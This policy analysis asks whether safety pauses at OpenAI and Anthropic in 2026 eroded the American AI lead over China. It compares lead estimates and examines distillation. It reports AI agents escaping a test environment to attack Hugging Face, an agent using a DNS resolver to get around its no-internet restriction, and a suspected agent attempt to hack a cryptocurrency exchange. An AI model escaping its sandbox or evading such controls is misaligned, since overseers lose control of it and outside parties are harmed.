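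OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes further tests that settled the question. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. The testers worried that it had seen the answers in training, so they built a new test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra did much better on this test than GPT-5.6 Sol while using far fewer tokens, and it found and used two previously unknown flaws. In a separate assessment led by experts, it built an attack that took over a well-protected browser when the browser opened a file.

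OpenAI released Astra in early September, about four weeks after announcing the slowdown. In its tests, Astra refused 91.5% of hacking requests written to get around its restrictions, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI attributed Astra's better alignment partly to long-running research, so the slowdown doesn't account for all of the improvement. The company initially limited the strongest hacking abilities to a small group of testers. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported the company's warning that the safeguards might interrupt legitimate tasks unrelated to security. Such interruptions burden users but aren't reflected in a release date.

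The longer interruptions at OpenAI followed accidents. In July, agents running on its models escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. It delayed its largest planned training run until August 28, while smaller runs continued (Fortune, 2026).

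Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model as It Detects Dark Signs* that OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research" and that its safety lead, Mia Glaese, said the company was "very far from everything running back to normal".

On September 20, an agent that was supposed to have no internet access found that it could reach a DNS resolver, a service that looks up website addresses, and used it to send questions to a public chatbot. OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models for the second time in less than three months, according to Kahn's *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (2026). Micah Carroll, who leads the company's preparations for self-improving AI, said that "all inference" for its most capable models had stopped. If that included internal use, researchers also lost a tool they rely on. OpenAI had resumed training by October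 24, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

The two pauses add up to about six weeks. A supporter of the China argument could attribute all six to caution, since a less careful rival might have had the same accidents and carried on. But OpenAI's own analysis suggests that the two weeks lost in July and August resulted from missing safeguards. The company had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest, and did not monitor every test in which a model could use tools. It later concluded from retrospective testing that the safeguards it was already using for its public products would have prevented the Hugging Face attack.

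Astra's slowdown, by contrast, followed a test result. It lasted about four weeks at most if counted from August 7, and it overlapped with the recovery from the July accident.

### Anthropic's six weeks and its 14-day limit

Anthropic postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November 2026 until at least January. This delay is easier to classify because Amodei said it was a precaution and followed no security incident. He called a six-week delay "very substantial" (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*). The company also moved more than 100 employees to safety work.

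The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026), a Reuters report, adds that staff used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in internal systems. Anthropic will wait longer if it is not satisfied in January. It has also delayed full internal use of one frontier model and paused the general release of new ones.

This is a development delay in the strict sense, and nothing in Anthropic's published reasons suggests that its framework required the delay. This case fits the idea of unilateral restraint more closely than any other in the table.

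On November 30 Amodei also announced that after Anthropic trains a model that "advances the frontier", it will wait 14 days before using that model in research meant to make future models more capable (Lotz 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). Reuters confirmed the 14 days and noted that Amodei had recommended 60 to 90. He said Anthropic might lengthen the period. OpenAI's leaders published their own proposals the same day, but these included no waiting period (Parekh 2026, *AI*), so for now the limit applies only to Anthropic.

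The purpose is to slow recursive self-improvement, in which each model helps build a better successor and progress speeds up. The rule costs less than 14 days per model, because researchers can keep working with the previous model while they wait. Suppose the new model lets them work r times as fast as the old one did. In the 14 days they do as much as the new model would have let them do in 14/r days, so the time lost is:

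14 × (1 − 1/r) days

| Speed with the new model, relative to the old | Lost in a 14-day wait | Lost in a 60-day wait | Lost in a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times | 2 days | 10 days | 15 days |
| 2 times | 7 days | 30 days | 45 days |

METR reported in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help as without it. During a 14-day waiting period, Anthropic would still have its previous model, so the wait would set it back less than a week unless the new model alone doubled the pace. The delay would be longer if each new model sped up research by much more, but the case for waiting would also be strongest then.

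### Restrictions from Washington

The government, not a safety framework, caused the most abrupt interruption of 2026. On June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which Anthropic restored 19 days later, on July 1. At the government's request, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6.

An executive order that month had called for a voluntary arrangement to let the government see leading models up to 30 days before release. The order said it did not create a licensing requirement, but an October analysis in Lawfare, a site on national security law, called the result a licensing system in practice.

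A model is equally unavailable to customers whether the government withdraws it or a company holds it back. But these cases provide no evidence on whether voluntary commitments slow American companies down. The administration behind them opposes new restrictions on AI, and the forced withdrawal lasted nearly three times as long as the largest loss of time a 14-day waiting period would cause if a new model doubled the pace of research. Anthropic had already finished and released the two models, so their withdrawal did not by itself postpone the next one.

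### What would have happened otherwise

Measuring how long safeguards have delayed American models requires knowing when each model would have appeared without them. The announcements leave this uncertain, partly because delays overlap with other problems. In September 2026, as Altman was discussing a voluntary safety pause with rival companies, heavy use of Astra had left OpenAI short of compute. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported that the company stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200-a-month plan. A company that is short of chips gives up less by pausing a training run, since it can use the chips to serve paying customers. This doesn't mean OpenAI's safety reasons were false, as the pause later that month followed a real escape, but some of the chip time lost to training may have had other uses.

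Companies also choose what to disclose. Amodei writes that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or "substantial chunks" of its commercial lead for its mission. Announcing a delay can help a company recruit or persuade legislators that it is responsible, so some companies may overstate how much safety had to do with it. Others may keep quiet about a delay that would reveal a dangerous model or an embarrassing failure. The reasons given for a known pause may also be incomplete. After the September escape, an outside research firm, Transluce AI, said it had found signs that an OpenAI agent might have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on the same weekend. OpenAI had not replied to questions about it when Fortune published its report.

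Work also continues while a model stays private. Fortune (2026) reported that in mid-August, while OpenAI's largest training run was still on hold, the number of experiments per researcher reached its highest level since the company began counting in January 2025. The count comes from OpenAI, and many small experiments may be worth less than one large run, but it suggests that research continued while the large run was on hold.

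Anthropic's decision to delay full internal use of one model should slow its later models more than withholding the model from customers would, because a developer that delays a release can usually still use the model internally.

Adding up different companies' delays does not show how much of the American lead they used, because the lead depends on whichever American model is best at a given moment. OpenAI's pauses ran from July to October, and Anthropic's began in November, after OpenAI had resumed training. If the two companies are about equally advanced, one can lose six weeks while the other continues, and the best American model may arrive almost on time. If the company that pauses is well ahead, the country loses more, up to the full six weeks. Against a Chinese developer that builds everything independently, a six-week loss would reduce a seven-month lead to about five and a half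 months.

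## How far Chinese models trail American ones

The seven-month lead in these examples is an average that Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, calculated for 2023 through the end of 2025. Over that period, the best Chinese model trailed the best American one by four to 14 months. Estimates from 2026 run from a few weeks to about nine months, and analysts reached very different figures for the same model within days of its launch. Whether American developers can delay without losing their lead depends a good deal on which estimate is right.

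### Turning scores into months

Epoch starts from its Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks (standard sets of tasks) into one score per model. The index uses item response theory, a statistical method that examiners use to compare students who answered different questions. The method estimates each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty together, so it can score models that have not been run on every benchmark, and success on a harder benchmark counts for more. On this scale GPT-5, OpenAI's main model of August 2025, scores 150.

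Epoch measures the gap on a given day by taking the best Chinese score so far and finding the last day on which the best American model was no better. It treats scores within one point as equal. The gap averages seven months across all days. The 14-month maximum comes from GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023 and no Chinese model surpassed until May 2024. In December 2025 the gap was about eight months, because no Chinese model had yet surpassed o3, released that April.

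Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released on April 20, 2026, scored 151.6. The first American model to score higher was Google's Gemini 3 Pro (153.5), released on November 18, 2025, so K2.6 started out five months behind. Three days after K2.6 appeared, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 159.4. That widened the gap in points but not in months, because the gap in months is counted from the date American models passed K2.6's level. It grows by one day every day until a better Chinese model comes out, so an estimate made in the week of a Chinese launch shows the gap near its smallest.

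Epoch AI also compared open-weight models with closed ones between January 1 and May 28, 2026. Nearly all leading Chinese models are open and the best American ones are closed, so this roughly compares the two countries. The open models trailed by four months on average, slightly more than the three months Epoch had found for 2023 to October 2025.

The four-month gap can't be compared with the seven-month gap to show that China is catching up, because Epoch used a more lenient rule for open models. Because scores are estimates, Epoch recalculated the index many times on random resamples of the benchmark results. It counted an open model as level with a closed one if the open model scored higher in at least 5% of those runs. If the open model's score has to be higher, the average gap grows to six months. The gap was eight points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, an improvement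 that took OpenAI eight and a half months.

All these figures measure how long ago American models were as good as Chinese models are now. A more useful figure for the China competition argument is how long Chinese developers will need to match today's American models. The pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) estimated both in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* Anthropic's Mythos Preview, from April 2026, would score about 161 on Epoch's index. If the overall Chinese trend continued, a Chinese model would reach that score in March 2027, 11 months later. Moonshot and Zhipu, at their own faster pace, would reach it in late December 2026, after almost nine months.

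These are forecasts, and the range for Moonshot alone is seven to ten and a half months. But the forward-looking gap tends to be longer than the one analysts usually quote when the leader has just made a big jump.

### The government's eight months

The best-documented official estimate comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government body that tests AI models. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and reported on May 1 that it trailed the best American models by about eight months. In CAISI's tests, V4 performed about as well as GPT-5. CAISI had earlier tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, from November 2025, and called it the most capable Chinese model at the time, but only a modest improvement on an earlier DeepSeek model.

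CAISI also uses a form of item response theory. The chance that a model with ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ is:

p = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(θ − δ)</sup>)

CAISI estimates that Chinese models trail American ones by about eight months, based on trend lines fitted to each country's best models. It used the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks to estimate each model's ability and each task's difficulty, on a scale where every 200 points triples the odds of success. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 scored 800, so GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time on a task that V4 solves half the time.

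V4 took nine benchmarks in five domains. The scores below show the percentage of tasks each model solved.

| Benchmark | Domain | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking | 71 | 46 | 32 |
| PortBench | Software engineering | 78 | 60 | 44 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Software engineering | 81 | 79 | 74 |
| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private set | Abstract reasoning | 79 | 63 | 46 |
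| FrontierScience | Natural sciences | 79 | 72 | 74 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Natural sciences | 96 | 91 | 90 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Mathematics | 100 | 92 | 97 |
| PUMaC 2024 | Mathematics | 96 | 95 | 96 |
| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | 99 | 94 | 96 |

V4 came within seven points of GPT-5.5 on six of the nine benchmarks, and it beat Opus 4.6 on four. It trailed GPT-5.5 by 33 points or more on the other three, so most of the eight-month gap comes from hacking, abstract puzzles and PortBench, which asks a model to rewrite a program in another language.

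DeepSeek itself estimated a shorter gap, writing in its technical report that V4 "trails state-of-the-art frontier models by approximately 3 to 6 months", as quoted in the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026). CAISI calculated that on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, V4 looked as good as American models only two months old.

### Objections to CAISI's method

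An agency that picks its own tests could pick the ones on which Chinese models do badly. CAISI says it committed to its benchmarks in advance, which rules out choosing them by their results, although someone still had to decide which abilities mattered.

The weighting is a more serious problem. CAISI weighted its five domains equally, so hacking and abstract reasoning made up two-fifths of V4's score, though each had only one benchmark. V4 did badly on both. CAISI also ran only some of the hacking tasks and estimated the rest of that score from the statistical model. But if every benchmark counted equally, three mathematics contests would make up a third of the total. All the leading models score above 90% on those, so they can't be used to distinguish a strong model from a slightly weaker one.

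Outsiders also cannot check PortBench, because CAISI built it, keeps the tasks private and had not yet published a full description. Keeping the tasks private helps keep developers from training on them, deliberately or by accident. The result does have some outside support. V4 trails GPT-5.5 by 34 points on PortBench and by 33 on the abstract puzzles, which were written by the ARC Prize Foundation, a group independent of CAISI.

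A developer could also object to the test setup. CAISI ran its hacking and software tests with one simple agent program and a fixed token budget, while companies tune such programs to their own models. CAISI applied the same limits to every model, and it reproduced DeepSeek's own GPQA score to check that it had configured V4 correctly. The limits may still lower some models' scores more than others'.

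CAISI is also not a neutral party, since it is part of a government that wants American companies to lead. Its report still found V4 cheaper to use than GPT-5.4 mini, the closest American equivalent, on five of seven benchmarks. Epoch, which has no such stake and relies on published results, found that Chinese models trail American ones by a similar margin.

### Kimi K3, one model with many gaps

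Moonshot published results on 35 benchmarks when it announced K3 in July 2026. By scaling01's count, K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. Two-thirds of the benchmarks tested vision or agent tasks, and none tested hacking, biology or chemistry. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) reports that K3 tied with GPT-5.6 Sol on Arena's general text ranking. OpenAI had released Sol only a week earlier.

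Scaling01 calculated K3's gap on Epoch's index, using a preliminary score, and on the index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, which ranked K3 third in the world.

| Index | Measured against the closest American models | Measured between trend lines |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis | 1.2 to 1.6 months | 2.9 months |
| Epoch | 4.4 to 5.3 months | 6.1 months |

The trend lines give a longer gap because they smooth out K3's sudden improvement. Scaling01 prefers Epoch's index, since agent tasks and short coding problems make up 58% of the other index. In Epoch's early results on FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems, K3 scored below the seven-month-old GPT-5.2 Pro.

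Commentators were just as divided. Ryan Fedasiuk, who thought the gap had shrunk to weeks, called his report "China has caught up in frontier AI". The conventional estimate was six to eight months, according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S. to couple of weeks*. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, put the gap at four months or more, with a median guess of six. He expected K3 to do worse in practice than on benchmarks, and said that each month now brings more progress than it used to.

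McGuire based his estimate of six months on a joint British and American test that covered only hacking. The two governments' testing institutes reported K3's results on ExploitBench, which contains 41 recent flaws in Chrome's V8 software (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). Shen (2026) reported in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that K3 scored 32.2%, while leading American models, which the institutes did not name, averaged 76.2%. The American models turned an average of 20 of the 41 flaws into attacks that could run any code on the target, while K3 did this with none of them.

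The institutes also had the models attack a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, K3 reached step 17 and the best American models reached 28.5. K3 finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two strongest American models finished it in six and seven of ten.

The institutes called the results preliminary. K3's overall hacking score came from ExploitBench alone, so it is less certain than other models' scores. The simulated network also had no defenders. The institutes tested the American models with safeguards switched off, an option ordinary customers don't have. A malicious user with K3's weights might therefore be able to do more than one with a normal subscription to a stronger American model, even though the American developers are well ahead.

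The assessment gives no figure in months. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gave one the same month for two slightly older Chinese models. On 70 short hacking tasks, Zhipu's GLM-5.2 matched American models released four months before it, but in the simulated network it got only as far as a model almost seven months older. The institute concluded that the best open models trailed by four to seven months, compared with six to ten for models from the first nine months of 2025. It also said its setup probably underestimates open models slightly.

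That gap sounds small beside K3's 32% against 76%, probably because the hacking ability of American models jumped in April 2026 with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. A Chinese model could match American models from February and still be far behind those from the summer. The British institute warned that its result did not predict whether open models would repeat the April jump. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* notes that CAISI's trend lines for hacking have risen for both countries' models since early 2025, with the Chinese models still behind.

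### Why the figures disagree

Many of the smallest reported gaps are given as percentages. Stanford University's AI Index 2026, an annual survey of the field, reported a 2.7% difference on a public leaderboard. According to ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 6% in June 2026, down from 9% in May and from an average of 10% to 15% over the year before. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported a new low of around 3%.

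The size of a percentage lead depends on the scale used to score the models. Leaderboards such as Arena turn people's votes into ratings. If the best American model has a rating of 1,500, a 2.7% lead over a Chinese model is about 40 points, and under the usual formula people would prefer the American model's answer about 56% of the time. Adding 1,000 points to every rating would leave those preferences unchanged but reduce the lead to 1.6%. Gaps can also look small near the top of a test. On GPQA, GPT-5.5 scores 96% and V4 scores 90%, but V4 gets two and a half times as many questions wrong.

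*Close, But How Close?* (2026), from the AI safety research program SPAR, compared three ways of measuring the gap and produced estimates from 1.4% to 6.8%. It also found that developers' published scores for their own models averaged five percentage points higher than independent evaluators' scores on the same benchmarks. This excess did not differ significantly between American and Chinese companies, but the study had only 194 comparable pairs of scores and could have missed a modest difference.

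So exaggerated reporting is a weak explanation for the Chinese models' poor results on private tests, and training aimed at public benchmarks is a better one. A developer can train a model on similar tasks for months and report its score honestly, but the improvement may not carry over to tasks the model has never seen. Epoch thinks this is plausible for open-weight models and warns that its own estimate of the gap is probably too low as a result.

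In late October 2026 Artificial Analysis revised its index, adding real software engineering, scientific research tasks, harder reasoning problems and more private tests. Under the old version, Moonshot's newest model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, ranked fourth in the world. *美国大模型为何再度领先？* (祁, 2026) reported that by early December it ranked twelfth. It scored 47, against 65 for Claude Fable 5.2 and 62 for both GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Neon. That put it 28% behind Claude Fable 5.2, whereas two months earlier China Daily had put the gap at 3%.

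The fall from fourth to twelfth somewhat exaggerates the change, since one company can hold several places and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google hold almost all of those above Kimi. 祁, who runs an AI business in China, thinks the revision is reasonable because the new tasks are closer to what customers want. He also suspects that the American lead has really grown, perhaps because American companies now use their models to build better ones. In *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Ahmed (2026) warned in late November that the gap could reach nine months. He blamed export controls, Chinese chips that are still maturing and a crackdown on distillation.

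Models that companies haven't released are harder to account for. Anthropic's staff had a version of Mythos Preview from February 24, 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. The general public got Fable 5, which scores about the same on Epoch's index, in June. Comparing public releases therefore dates that level of ability about three and a half months after Anthropic's staff had it. Chinese companies also use their models before releasing them, so only the difference between American and Chinese delays should be added to the gap. Scaling01 guesses that more thorough American safety testing accounts for about a month.

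### Who uses which number

People who want tighter export controls cite both large and small gaps. McGuire argued in April that the controls had helped the United States gain its seven-month lead, and that closing the loopholes would produce a lead of years. Anthropic wrote in a paper on where the two countries might stand in 2028 that Chinese labs are "not far behind" in the intelligence of their models, and concluded that the United States must protect its much larger advantage in compute. Its argument depends on the gap being small, even though Anthropic has delayed its own next model.

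In July, Sacks first reacted to K3 by saying that regulation would lose America the race, and later said that the "Kimi Panic" should stop because America was ahead. These statements are compatible if he meant that America leads now but heavy regulation would eventually erase its lead. But someone who believes the lead is secure enough to make panic unnecessary can't also claim that every week of delay is too dangerous. He would have to show that a particular rule would cause delays long and frequent enough to erase the lead.

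If Fedasiuk's figure is right and China is only weeks behind, a one-month pause by American developers could put China ahead. People who accept the figure also have to explain how the gap got so small while those developers were mostly releasing models on schedule, and copying is one possible explanation.

British officials at UK AISI treat the gap as the time that organizations defending computer networks have to prepare before anyone can download a model with today's best hacking skills. On this view, a lead is valuable partly because it gives time to improve security. SPAR worries that developers close to parity may invest less in safety, citing theoretical models in which they do.

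### Measured against the delays

The longest recent interruptions were OpenAI's two-week training pause in July, its second pause of about four weeks in the autumn, and an interruption of at least six weeks to Anthropic's next model. The table shows how much of the American lead each would use up if the leading developer paused and its Chinese rival copied nothing, which is the worst case for the United States.

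| Lead | Two weeks | Four weeks | Six weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months (K3 on the Artificial Analysis index, July) | 31% | 61% | 92% |
| 4 months (Epoch, open against closed models) | 11% | 23% | 34% |
| 7 months (Epoch, United States against China) | 7% | 13% | 20% |
| 8 months (CAISI on DeepSeek V4 Pro) | 6% | 11% | 17% |

A single pause comes close to using up the lead only in the top row. That row's estimate also has the weakest support, because it dates from launch week and relies on an index whose later version, with more private tests, put Moonshot's next model well behind. On the other three estimates, a developer could take the longest of these pauses once and keep at least about two-thirds of the lead.

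Most of these estimates compare released models, so they already reflect the time American developers spent on testing before each release. A seven-month lead is what remained after those safeguards. The lead would probably have been longer without them, as supporters of the no-safeguards version of the argument could say, but only by about a month if scaling01's guess is right.

The uncertainty about the lead is also larger than the delays. Epoch estimates the lead at four months and CAISI at eight, a difference nearly three times the length of Anthropic's pause. A government that wanted to apply Amodei's limit would learn more from measuring the lead more accurately than from arguing over whether a test should take two weeks or four.

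If American developers stopped development for six weeks with every new model, and Chinese developers kept their pace and copied nothing, a seven-month lead would be gone after the fifth model and a four-month lead after the third.

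## Distillation and whether a lead lasts

Chinese developers copy from American models, and the more they depend on copying, the more an American pause slows them down too. How much they depend on it is disputed. American officials call copying the main reason the gap has narrowed, while several researchers who train models think it is a minor one.

### How one model trains another

Distillation uses a strong model, called the teacher, to train another, called the student. A developer collects a set of prompts, sends them to the teacher, discards the bad answers and trains the student to reproduce the good ones. The student predicts each answer one token at a time, and the training algorithm adjusts its weights to make the teacher's wording more likely. For a prompt x and an answer made of tokens y<sub>1</sub>, y<sub>2</sub> and so on, the algorithm minimizes:

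loss = −[log p(y<sub>1</sub> | x) + log p(y<sub>2</sub> | x, y<sub>1</sub>) + …]

Here p is the probability the student gives to the token the teacher wrote. The loss would be zero if the student were certain to write the same answer.

The original method, which Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean published in 2015, trains the student on the teacher's probabilities. If the teacher gives "Paris" a 90% probability of being the next word and "Lyon" 2%, the student trains on both numbers. Customers of a closed model normally see only "Paris", so what people now call distillation is mostly training on another model's finished text, which gives the student less to learn from.

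AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, describes a small case of distillation. In 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and had a smaller OpenAI model translate them, producing 10,750 examples in two languages. They used these to further train one of Alibaba's Qwen models. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the method appeals to developers short of chips because they can use one expensive query many times.

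Someone who steals a model's weights has the whole model and can run it with its full capabilities the same day. A distiller has only a sample of the model's output, and still needs its own trained model to act as the student and the chips to train it on that sample.

### What the student learns

DeepSeek used R1 to train several smaller models, including four sizes of Qwen, on about 800,000 examples. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares their scores with R1's. The size column gives the number of parameters a model uses for each token.

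| Model | Size (billions) | AIME (contest math) | MATH (easier math) | GPQA (graduate-level science) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1, the teacher | 37 | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen student | 32 | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen student | 14 | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen student | 7 | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen student | 1.5 | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest student model is about 25 times smaller than R1 and reaches most of R1's score on MATH, but less than half of R1's score on GPQA. Some of each student's ability came from Alibaba's original training, so these scores overstate what distillation from R1 added.

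Narrow skills are the easiest to transfer through distillation. In *Why Can Distillation Work with Limited Resources?*, fewer than 920 examples noticeably improved a model's reasoning. Factual knowledge transfers less well. OpenAI's "mini" models, which Epoch AI treats as distilled from the larger ones, often do worse on tests of recall.

Reinforcement learning is the hardest part of training to copy through distillation. A model attempts a task many times, a program checks the results, and training strengthens whatever worked. The attempts have to come mostly from the model being trained, because the aim is to correct its own habits, so a rival's answers can't replace them. Generating these attempts uses most of the compute.

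### OpenAI's and Anthropic's accusations

OpenAI made its accusation against DeepSeek within days of R1's release in January 2025 but published little evidence. It gave more detail in a memo to the House committee on competition with China on February 12, 2026. According to Taipei Times (2026), OpenAI accused DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American research. The News' *OpenAI warns US lawmakers over DeepSeek AI threat* adds that OpenAI had traced some activity to accounts associated with DeepSeek employees, who had written code to automatically collect outputs for distillation.

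Eleven days later Anthropic published *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). The company accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, in breach of its terms of service and its ban on commercial access from China.

| Developer | Exchanges with Claude | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, politically safe replies to sensitive questions |
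| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, computer vision |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | Coding by agents, tool use |

Anthropic said it had identified each company with high confidence. Account data matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and the timing of MiniMax's activity matched its published product plans. In some cases other companies had seen the same behavior on their own platforms. Anthropic published its counts and reasoning but not the underlying records, so outsiders largely have to trust its attribution. Anthropic also competes with the accused companies and campaigns for export controls.

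The evidence against MiniMax is the most informative, because Anthropic detected the activity before MiniMax had released the model it was training. MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its launch.

DeepSeek and its parent, High-Flyer, did not immediately answer Reuters' questions about the OpenAI memo. In July 2026, American officials raised the matter with Chinese regulators in Chengdu. The regulators defended distillation and said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but made no concrete commitments, according to AsiaOne. After the National Security Agency and two other American agencies accused six Chinese companies in September, China's commerce ministry called the charges groundless and threatened countermeasures, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026)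 in the state-run Global Times.

The ministry also complained of a double standard, and it has a point. Distillation is legal, and American companies routinely distill their own models. Interconnects' *The distillation panic* reports that Elon Musk answered "Partly" when asked in court whether his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's technology. Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute told Congress in April 2026 that xAI was among the companies that had accused Chinese developers of the same thing. But Anthropic's complaint was mainly about the fraudulent accounts, which the ministry's defense of the technique doesn't address.

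### How much the copying contributed

Anthropic's records may show that Chinese companies collected answers, but not how much those answers improved the companies' models. The NSA, CISA and FBI make the strongest claim in their joint September 2026 advisory on Chinese distillation campaigns. They call distillation the "core—not merely a supplement" of the six companies' strategy, and say it significantly shortens the companies' development time.

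The agencies infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, which is weak support for a claim about results. Some of the dates are also hard to reconcile. The agencies say DeepSeek used GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, among other models, to train R1 and V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025. R1 came out in January 2025, GPT-5 in August and Sonnet 4.5 in September. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, but then the copying can't explain the performance that alarmed investors in January.

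Their claim about Kimi K3 has a similar problem. They say Moonshot trained it on significant data extracted from Claude Fable 5, as the White House had also alleged. But Fable 5 became publicly available in June, and Moonshot announced K3 on July 16. Nathan Lambert, who has helped build the open Olmo models at the research institute Ai2, concluded in *How distillation is used today* that Fable 5 probably had no effect on K3 as a teacher model, though it might help later models.

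In *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, on his blog Interconnects, Lambert had also looked at the volumes Anthropic reported. At 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, Moonshot and MiniMax could have collected 150 to 400 billion tokens. He thought this was enough to improve a model meaningfully, since Olmo 3 had used a similar kind of dataset with 20 billion tokens. He considered DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges negligible.

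That last judgment may be slightly premature. At the same rate, DeepSeek's exchanges total 1.5 to 3.75 billion tokens, not far below the roughly 4 billion in the R1 examples that trained the Qwen students. A small dataset can teach a lot to a model that lacks a skill, but it would do much less for a developer that already has strong models, as DeepSeek did.

Other practitioners also doubt that copying explains most of the progress. In *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, Beren (2026), who works at the AI company Zyphra, describes a rival's answers as a cheap way to get a model started before reinforcement learning produces most of the improvement. DeepSeek trained one version of R1 by reinforcement learning alone, without any starting examples, and it worked, though the result was clumsier and less efficient. If the agencies are right that DeepSeek also distilled data for V3, this version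 of R1 had some American help too, because it started from V3's base model. Beren adds that American companies pay human experts to write the kind of worked solutions that Chinese companies take from American models. China has plenty of such experts. Zyphra also distills, so Beren has practical experience with it and a reason to play it down.

A US official told Reuters that the US government considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason the gap between American and Chinese AI has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations called distillation one of several factors, along with engineering, algorithms and data.

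The closest available estimate is a weak guess by Epoch AI that distillation lets a developer match a stronger model's broad abilities with several times less compute, but not ten times less. In 2025 Anthropic alone spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Scott Alexander equated a tenfold compute advantage with a lead of one to two years. If "several times" means three, and each doubling of compute represents the same amount of time, the saving equals about half of that lead, or six to 11 months. That would be as large as the American lead. Both inputs are guesses, so the calculation supports only the conclusion that distillation could matter a great deal to companies with few chips.

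### What a pause costs against a rival that copies

In the formula, f is the share of an American delay that a Chinese rival inherits. A high estimate of what distillation has contributed so far doesn't necessarily imply a high f, because Chinese developers can still copy the current American model if the next one arrives six weeks late. Lambert notes that the strongest model is often not the best teacher, and that open projects have struggled to update their recipes to use stronger ones. So a six-week American delay sets a Chinese company back very little, even if losing all access might set it back many months.

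Rivals also learn from a release without copying its outputs, as they did from o1, and this raises f. Epoch AI notes that a small academic team knew only the outlines of the design of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, but came close to reproducing it within seven months of its release.

None of these writers gives a value for f, so the table uses 0.1 for the view that copying matters little, 0.8 for the agencies' view and 0.4 for a view in between. It also assumes that the best American developers stop development for six weeks with every new model.

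| f | Lead lost at each six-week stop | Stops that use up a four-month lead | Stops that use up a seven-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 weeks | about 3 | about 5 |
| 0.1 | 5.4 weeks | about 3 | about 6 |
| 0.4 | 3.6 weeks | about 5 | about 8 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 weeks | about 14 | about 25 |

If Lambert and Beren are right, China's copying barely reduces what American developers would lose by pausing. If the agencies are right, those developers could pause with model after model for years without losing their lead. Officials who call distillation the core of China's strategy and also warn that a short pause would hand China the lead are therefore making claims that are hard to reconcile. The people with the best reason to worry about a pause are those who think China's progress is its own. Ryan Fedasiuk comes close to this position. He put the gap at a few weeks, and in *How to Stop China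 from Freeriding on American AI* (2026) he argues that distillation explains less of China's recent performance than Washington would like to believe.

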